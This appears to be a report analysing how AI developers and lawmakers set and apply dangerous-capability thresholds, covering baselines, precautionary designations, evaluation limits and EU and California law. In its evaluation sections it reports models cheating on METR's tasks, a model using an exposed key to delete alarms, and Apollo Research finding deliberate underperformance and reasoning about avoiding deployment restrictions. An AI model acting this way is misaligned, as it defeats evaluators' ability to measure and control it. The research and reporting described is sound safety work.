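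Other companies have used baselines without a date. According to Williams and colleagues, Microsoft considered in its 2025 framework what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' policies, found that the policies were inconsistent about whether the baseline includes the most dangerous AI models already available. California's law also sets a baseline by excluding information that is already public.

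### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory used an internet-only baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus not known to cause disease.

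The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for this second group, and also blocked email and messaging so that they couldn't ask an expert. Staff told participants what to produce but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

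The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of its level without AI or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the 6.6 per cent success rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

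Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced success, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 per cent. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. But the AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

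The internet group's results surprised the researchers. They had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it, compared with 69 per cent of the AI group. Other tasks proved much harder than expected. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If even the researchers misjudged what novices can do with the internet, a company that assumes a baseline instead of measuring it could be badly wrong about uplift.

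The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make an average novice many times more likely to succeed than the internet alone did. For the core sequence, the pooled estimate was that the models multiplied the chance of success by 1.32. From a baseline of 6.6 per cent, that would mean about two more successes per hundred novices.

The trial cannot show how those models compared with the tools of 2021 or the AI of 2023, because no group was limited to those older tools. It also didn't test any later model, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's conclusion in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They provided the laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to obtain, but they also limited participants to 156 hours, while Anthropic's older wording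 gave attackers up to a year. A threat may also come from an unusually able novice, and an average is little evidence of what such a person could do.

### When the baseline moves

If a company compares each new model with whatever is available on the day of release, every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose that risk starts at 1 and a rule forbids any release that adds more than 25 per cent. Ten successive releases each add 10 per cent to the risk left by the last. The total is then

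1 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

Each release stays well within the limit, yet together they raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level. If the company had compared every model with the starting point, the third would have exceeded the limit, because its risk was 1.1³, or about 1.33, times the starting level.

A stricter limit might not help much, because the company could divide the same progress into smaller releases. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that the increases compound when several companies follow the same rule. If ten companies each add 1 per cent a month, risk grows by about 10 per cent a month and more than triples in a year. A limit on the rate of increase would be better, but someone would have to add up all ten companies' contributions.

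Measurement makes the problem worse, because a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' could not distinguish a 10 per cent increase from no increase. If each of ten releases added 10 per cent, a company that ran such a trial on each one, using the previous release as the baseline, would probably find no significant uplift every time and could report each result honestly. It would have a much better chance of detecting the combined increase, but only if it compared the latest release with the original baseline.

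Some industries avoid this by agreeing on a stable reference point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that most mature safety-critical industries check whether a system meets predefined criteria within a stable baseline. AI developers use different baselines and compare themselves with one another, so risk across the industry can rise undetected. The ten-release example exaggerates the danger if defences improve at the same time, but a company that makes only release-day comparisons cannot tell whether defences have improved enough.

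### When the baseline stays still

Freezing the baseline creates the opposite problem. Suppose a small company builds a model exactly as good as the ones people can already download for free, and 15 groups in 100 succeed with it. That is nearly double the success rate with the best AI of 2023, so the model may cross a threshold and need safeguards, even though any group it refuses to help can download an equally good model. The safeguards would cost the company money and frustrate biology students without making an attack noticeably less likely.

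If the baseline is a fixed year, nearly every new model might cross the threshold after a few years, including the weakest, so the threshold would no longer identify the models that need the most attention. The Frontier Model Forum says that a fixed year prevents a "shifting goalpost" but may be too inflexible in the long term.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes testing open-weight models according to how they compare with the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Open-weight models that exceed the best closed models would receive the most intensive testing, those about equal would go through standardised tests, and those well below would need only light checks. This directs scarce testers to the models most likely to add something new. But the standard moves as closed models improve, so a model well below the best of 2028 could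 be more dangerous than anything available in 2026 and still receive only light checks.

Using closed models as the baseline also has a drawback. A developer can block dangerous requests to a model it runs on its own servers, but people who download a model can remove its refusals. An open-weight model with the same abilities as the best closed one may therefore give criminals a great deal that they couldn't get before.

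### The argument for marginal risk

The case for comparing a model with what is already available can be set out as follows:

1. A company should judge a release by the difference it makes to the world.
2. Companies can compare models more reliably than they can estimate total risk.
3. If an equally capable model is already available, releasing another makes little difference.
4. A company should therefore judge a release against what is already available.

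The premise about making a difference can excuse everyone at once. Meta's 2025 framework, since replaced, put a model in its highest risk category only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can say the catastrophe would have happened without its model. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have prevented the cancer by protecting him, but some courts would hold every mine liable.

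The premise about measurement is stronger because AI developers lack the kind of failure data that aviation regulators have. Those data let regulators set limits on total risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). For cases where nobody can establish the correct results, *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a new AI system with the process it will replace.

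When a new process replaces an old one, the old one stops running, so comparing the two shows how the danger will change. A new AI model usually joins the existing ones instead, so it may increase the total danger even if it is no more dangerous than any of them. Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because a company may exaggerate what its model can do or keep its safeguards confidential.

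The claim that a second model makes little difference depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, it holds only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely, since two models may have complementary strengths. The claim is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, more people get hurt as more people use it, regardless of what other chatbots do.

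*marginal risk is bs* compares AI companies to a badly run biological laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory cannot excuse itself by pointing to an equally careless one nearby. This is a good objection to asking only whether a laboratory is worse than its neighbours, but not to considering marginal risk at all. Adding the second laboratory raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent, so its marginal risk, honestly estimated, is reason enough to condemn it.

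Marginal risk becomes misleading when the danger is very large. If two developers each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the second adds

p × (1 − p).

When p is 1 per cent, the second developer adds 0.99 percentage points, almost all of its own risk. When p is 90 per cent, it adds only 9 points, because the catastrophe would probably happen without it. A commenter raised a similar case, and the post's author agreed that the original argument had been too simple. The correction doesn't help companies much, since a company's marginal risk can look small because the total risk is already very high.

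### The argument for absolute risk

The opposing argument begins with the people who might be harmed:

1. What matters to them is the total risk, whichever companies contributed to it.
2. Some levels of total risk are unacceptable.
3. Many small additions can bring the total to such a level.
4. Each company should therefore keep the absolute risk from its own models within a limit.

The premises are hard to dispute, but they do not quite establish the conclusion. They show that someone should watch the total, but one company acting alone may be unable to reduce it. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it changed its policy, which had committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

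Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them has to stop. The argument also suits a company that would lose money by stopping, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence that stopping would achieve nothing.

The right limit is also unclear, and a dated baseline does not settle it, because 2.6 times the risk of 2023 could be tolerable or disastrous, depending on how great the risk was in 2023. A dated baseline measures marginal risk from a fixed starting point, although it may seem to measure absolute risk.

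The two measures are most useful together. The increase since a fixed date helps show whether society needs to respond, and the increase over what is available today helps show whether one company's safeguards would achieve much. If the first increase is large and the second is small, the company has a case for asking governments to act, but no grounds for telling the public there is little danger.

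Anthropic's current policy partly reflects this. Anthropic promises to disclose when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their share of the total is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. This gives readers more to judge by, although Anthropic still makes the estimates.

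OpenAI uses different baselines at different stages. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether the model has crossed its weapons threshold. When it then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rival models that have crossed the same threshold. The clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when rivals do so also depend on a comparison with the present day.

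### Open-weight models and better defences

Open-weight releases raise the baseline of what is available today. In the example with four baselines, suppose that a single open-weight release had raised the success rate from 8 to 15 per cent, nearly doubling the danger. The next model raises the rate to 16 per cent and appears to add almost nothing, although it would have doubled the danger if it had come first. The same company may release both models, in which case it benefits from a baseline that it raised itself.

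Better defences lower the baseline. If companies that make DNA screen their orders more carefully, fewer attackers succeed, whatever AI they use. Suppose new defences halve every success rate in the example. Groups with the best AI of 2023 now succeed 4 per cent of the time, groups with today's models 7.5 per cent, and groups with the new model 8 per cent. Groups with the new model still succeed twice as often as groups with the 2023 models, but no more often than groups with the 2023 models did before the defences improved.

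Whether the new model counts as dangerous therefore depends on which past conditions the company uses as its baseline. OpenAI's wording uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's uses the AI models of 2023. Neither mentions the defences of those years. A tester who followed the wording literally would compare old and new tools under today's defences and find that the model had doubled the danger. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering existing protections, including the many unrelated to AI, when judging whether an attack is feasible in the real world.

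Companies have some reason to be cautious about assuming that defences will reduce a model's risk. A government can cut the budget for screening, and a defence that works in a rich country may not exist in a poor one, but an open-weight model remains available indefinitely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cautions that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm a model could cause later.

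## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Once a company has worded a threshold and chosen a baseline, it still has to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. Tests often leave this uncertain, so the decision depends on how much proof the company requires. It could strengthen its safeguards only when tests show that the model has the dangerous ability, or it could strengthen them unless tests rule the ability out. The second standard is like that of a medicines regulator, which keeps a drug off the market while it remains in doubt. The two standards lead to different decisions only when the tests are inconclusive.

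Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times treated a model as having crossed a threshold because they could not rule out that it had. This is known as a precautionary designation.

### How much doubt is enough

The right standard depends on what the safeguards cost and what they would prevent. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the loss they would prevent if it has. Without safeguards, the expected loss is p × L. With them, the company pays C whether or not the model is dangerous. It should therefore act when

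p > C ÷ L.

If the safeguards cost 2 and would prevent a loss of 100, the company should act whenever the probability is above 2 per cent. At 10 per cent, it would spend 2 to avoid an expected loss of 10. Meteorologists use the same rule to decide when a frost forecast justifies protecting an orchard.

A company that adds safeguards only when a model has more likely than not crossed a threshold is using a 50 per cent cutoff. That cutoff makes sense if the burden of the safeguards is half as large as the loss they would prevent, which is unlikely when the safeguard is a chatbot filter and the loss is a pandemic. When the burden is small and the potential harm is severe, weighing the two favours adding safeguards unless the company can rule out that the model has the dangerous ability.

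L has to allow for the possibility that a dangerous model never causes a disaster. If crossing the threshold brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000, L is 100. If the safeguards would prevent only half of that loss, L falls to 50 and the company should act above 4 per cent. C has to include harm caused by the safeguards, such as refusing to help people who defend hospital networks. The rule also assumes the decision is final, although a company can often apply safeguards while it continues testing and remove them later.

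A more serious problem is that nobody knows p. There is no record of past crossings to calculate it from, and if experts' estimates range from 1 to 10 per cent, they fall on both sides of the 2 per cent line. The rule also gives strange results when the loss is enormous. If L is 10 million, a cost of 2 is justified at odds of 1 in 5 million. No test could rule out an ability with that much confidence, so the company would have to guard every model it has ever made. In practice, "cannot rule out" must mean something looser, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has attached a probability to it when announcing these designations.

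### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's earlier policy placed the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic explained that it had to apply stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against the theft of a model's weights and the use of the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

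Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed these protections. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold to be cleared without them. Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks that stand in for weapons work, including acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come near the threshold, so Anthropic could still clear a model under the same standard of proof.

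Precaution was fairly easy in this case because Anthropic had begun preparing the protections after the previous launch and expected the filters that block dangerous answers to need only moderate extra computing power. It also wanted to practice running the protections before they became essential, a benefit the simple rule doesn't include. The company said it might switch the protections off if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold.

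A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 is a provisional decision, which is easier to reverse and less useful as a warning to others. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but acknowledged in February 2026 that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

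### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having High capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked the agent ten very hard questions that required extensive searches of scientific literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. On hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. Seven experts who spent a few hours with the system thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

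OpenAI justified its decision by the direction of progress. Its previous models had already been on the cusp of High, and it argued that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a good answer to the problem of a moving baseline, but it doesn't show which improvement makes the difference, and it applies equally well to every later model. In August OpenAI used nearly the same words about GPT-5. A precautionary designation can therefore become permanent without anyone establishing that the original model had the ability.

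In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision as an example for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a forum post on the launch, was more sceptical. It objected that OpenAI had not said whether it had put its High security controls in place, and that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it had. If so, the public can see that a company has been cautious in its rating but cannot tell how much protection the rating brought.

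### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI developed a more systematic way of ruling out an ability in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen quickly, from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

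OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company examined past incidents that had caused severe harm in these ways and found that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do more damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose a test for each skill and called the passing scores "canary thresholds". A model that fails any test probably lacks a skill that all of those incidents required. But a model may pass all three and still fall short of High, because the practice networks used for testing have no defenders who might notice and interrupt the attack.

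GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It solved 12 of 15 practice networks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and did about as well as its predecessor on the other two tests. A network counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found a clear improvement in simulated network attacks, from 68 to 86 per cent, but no clear improvement in finding and exploiting flaws. The model solved nothing in Irregular's harder test of planning attacks with many stages.

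OpenAI rated the model High because it could no longer rule High out. A company that required proof would probably not have done so on these results. In the same card, OpenAI ruled out High for AI self-improvement, so its standard did not lead to a High rating for every new model in every category. The basis for the cybersecurity rating was easy to miss in public statements. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which sounds like a finding that it had reached the threshold.

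### Astra

Precaution is more burdensome at OpenAI's Critical level than at its High level. For a High model, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to meet the Critical threshold. One is the ability to find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The other is the ability to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general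 goal.

OpenAI based its August announcement on a few days of tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI reported on 18 August that a significant number of projects were still on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. During this test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

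In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack on a well-defended browser. The attack ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a web page. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

This is strong evidence of the kind of ability the threshold describes, but it does not quite match the wording. The threshold requires "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's post gives results for a browser, its JavaScript software and an operating system. The post does not explain how much the experts guided Astra. It also reports no complete attack on an organisation's network, although Astra needed to meet only one of the two conditions. OpenAI had to generalise from these results, which seems reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the hardest targets. OpenAI promised more detail in Astra's system card.

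The change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" had less practical effect than the August announcement. OpenAI had already paused the work and strengthened its controls. When it declared Astra Critical, it said in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release, and it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. Because OpenAI had acted while it was still unsure, it had more than three weeks to prepare before it reached that finding.

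### When tests stop separating models

A test is useful only if dangerous and harmless models tend to get different results. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and models that have crossed it pass a certain test 99 per cent of the time. If models below the threshold pass 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model has crossed it from 10 to about 35 per cent. Two years later, models below the threshold might pass 90 per cent of the time, and a pass would then raise the probability only to 11 per cent.

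Failing the test would still lower the probability to about 1 per cent. Developers can therefore use easy tests, such as OpenAI's canary tests, to show that a model is probably below the threshold, long after passing them has stopped being good evidence that a model is above it. But fewer models fail these tests each year, and the tests will no longer serve this purpose once every new model passes.

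Anthropic described this situation in biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too easy to support a strong argument that the risk was high. Long laboratory trials could in principle settle the matter, but by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

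Anthropic had the same problem with its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR found in its review that models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test would miss. But all 16 worked for Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer, and their opinions were not independent of one another.

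Sometimes a test gives no clear result because the testers cannot agree on what counts as passing. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often tried to cheat, so the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
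|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside METR's reliable range |

If the threshold were 40 hours, GPT-5.6 would be below it under METR's usual method and above it under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread to a bathroom scale on which a pair of boots adds nearly 3,000 pounds. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

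Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that the model could have. Excluding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks.

The right choice also depends on the threat. A faked result is a failure if the danger is that a model could replace researchers, but if the danger is a cyberattack, an unexpected way around the rules may be the ability testers are looking for. In one of OpenAI's practice networks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alarms and finish the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model could not finish the task. The system card therefore records a failure at evading detection, even though the model had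 earlier evaded it in a way that a real intruder might.

### The incentive not to declare

The cost-loss rule assumes that the decision-maker bears both the cost and the loss. A company pays for its safeguards, but the public would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose that only 5 of the 100 would fall on the company. If it considers only its own interests, it will act when the probability is above 40 per cent (2 ÷ 5) instead of 2 per cent. The company has more reason not to declare a crossing when doing so costs more. If a declaration also means a pause that brings the cost to 4, the company will wait for 80 per cent, and at a cost above 5, no evidence would be enough.

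In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as Williams and Freund recount. The protections for Opus 4 were affordable, and the company applied them while still in doubt, but it expected that protections for higher levels might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. In February 2026, before reaching those levels, it dropped the pledge, which Semafor describes as a "binary trigger". Its policy therefore no longer required a pause when it told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold.

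This sequence fits the incentive but does not prove that the incentive influenced any particular judgement. Anthropic's progress had also sped up by the time it told investors, and the company had publicly explained why it thought its old promises were unworkable. Outsiders generally find it hard to distinguish a company that is reluctant to declare that a threshold has been crossed from one that is honestly uncertain.

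OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence on the other side, since the company delayed valuable work because of a doubt. But OpenAI could also benefit from a high rating. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, and a Critical rating is a sign to those customers that the product is powerful. A company may therefore be too slow to declare that a threshold has been crossed in AI research, where doing so mostly causes it problems, but less reluctant in cybersecurity.

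If a company must act only once it finds a dangerous ability, it can avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed by not looking for the ability. Requiring the company to act unless it can rule the ability out gives it a reason to test, though it still has a reason to prefer tests that make the model look weak. OpenAI guards against one form of this by counting a model's refusals as correct answers when it judges whether a biology threshold has been crossed. It is harder to correct for a model that answers badly on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deception and found that the model sometimes did this on questions about biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

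### Outside evaluators and compulsory reports

An outside evaluator has less to lose than the company from an unwelcome finding, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how well Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions. However, evaluators need the company's permission to test an unreleased model. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this arrangement, which doesn't show that OpenAI changed the conclusions, but readers can't know what METR would have written without it. Independence also doesn't make a bad test reliable, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, so outside findings are only advisory.

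Another remedy is to require the same work whatever the company concludes. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, because it did not want to rely only on its increasingly subjective judgements about the research threshold. It wrote a report on Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the model was below that threshold. Anthropic would have had to write the report either way, so avoiding that work was no longer a reason to conclude that the model was below the threshold. Since February 2026, the company's policy has required broader risk reports every three to six months.

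Anthropic still writes these reports, decides what to remove from the public versions, and judges whether a new model is "clearly" more capable than an old one. Outside review is required only in certain circumstances, some of which depend on Anthropic itself finding that a model has crossed a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, so a review can happen even if management does not want one. A critical review could embarrass the company, but it would not by itself require stronger safeguards or a pause.

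## Legal definitions and how they are updated

A company can replace its own definition within weeks if it finds it unworkable, but a legislature usually takes much longer, and the companies it regulates can challenge its wording in court. Legislators therefore have to choose which parts of a definition to set in the statute and which to leave to officials or the companies. The European Union and three US states have made this choice differently.

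### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the models.

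This definition has no figure for deaths or financial losses, and a provider could dispute almost every part of it. *Article 51* of the Act (European Commission website) therefore requires officials to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros.

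A provider whose model passes the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it may argue that the model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. For example, a developer whose expensive training run produced a mediocre model could submit its poor test results. Under Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must reject the argument if the provider fails to substantiate it. Doubt therefore counts against the provider, much as it does when a company treats a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out.

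The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the figure. According to the copy of Article 51 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. An annex lists the criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

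The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which alters a detail of a law without a full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, describes the figure as an initial threshold that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks.

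Updating the EU's compute threshold is difficult because more efficient algorithms and cheaper computing call for opposite changes. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, so an equally capable model would fall below the threshold in the third year. As computing gets cheaper, many models well behind the leaders would rise above it. Raising the threshold to exclude those models would miss more of the efficient ones, while lowering it to include the efficient models would also include a larger number of harmless ones. The Commission's power to classify individual models helps because no single threshold can solve both problems.

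The Act's purpose also contains a tension, because the Commission may update the figure to keep singling out the most advanced models even though a model does not become safer when others overtake it.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's definition covers many possible dangers without telling a developer which to analyse. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act, names four. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document based mainly on the Code, describes them as follows:

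- Cyber offence: enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: enabling attacks or accidents by making them easier to carry out or more harmful.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

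A developer must always analyse these four risks and look for others. In METR's version, the developer starts with a broad review of risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Possible subjects include economic security, the concentration of power and animal welfare. It draws on incident reports, evidence from use after release, and information from regulators. The developer then selects further risks according to whether they come from the model's advanced capabilities, how many people they could affect, how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could undo it.

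This open category requires developers to search for risks, whereas the "unknown unknowns" rating that OpenAI abandoned required a score. Its value depends on what the developer records. In METR's example, the developer explains in its model cards why it included or excluded each risk it considered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only the Code's four categories. That may be a sound judgement, but the framework does not list any risks that OpenAI considered and rejected, so a reader of that document cannot tell how extensively the company searched.

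The Code also leaves developers to decide how much of each risk is acceptable. METR suggests a cyber threshold at which a model can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours, but notes that the Code does not prescribe this or any other threshold. Two developers could therefore analyse the same four risks and set very different thresholds for each.

### From an incident to a ban

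The EU took a different approach to AI-generated intimate images. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to delay and simplify some of its duties. The proposal did not ban such images. In late December, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under a separate law on online platforms.

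In March the Parliament and the Council each added a ban to their version of the amendments, and they agreed on a common text in May. The amendments took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From 2 December 2026, they ban AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The law took effect about seven months after the scandal, and companies had four more months to comply. The process was quick partly because a suitable bill was already in progress. If the scandal had come a year later, the Commission would probably have had to draft a new bill.

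People had already been using AI to make fake sexual images since at least 2017, and NIST had included obscene and abusive content in its 2024 list of risks. Grok made the images free and easy to produce inside a large social network. The scandal evidently influenced legislators more than years of warnings had.

The ban is one of the Act's prohibited practices, which apply regardless of how much computing power went into a model or whether it has systemic risk. This scope suits the harm, because a small model that anyone can download can produce such images. Each image may injure only one person, so a definition built around large disasters would not have covered the harm.

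### Catastrophic risk in California

California built its law around large disasters. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

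- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes chatbots. A developer can therefore defend itself by showing that the information is in a textbook, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it, which avoids part of the moving-baseline problem.

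Property includes intangible property such as data, but a fall in share value does not count as a loss of property. If a cyberattack destroys $700 million of data and lowers the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $700 million counts, which is below the threshold.

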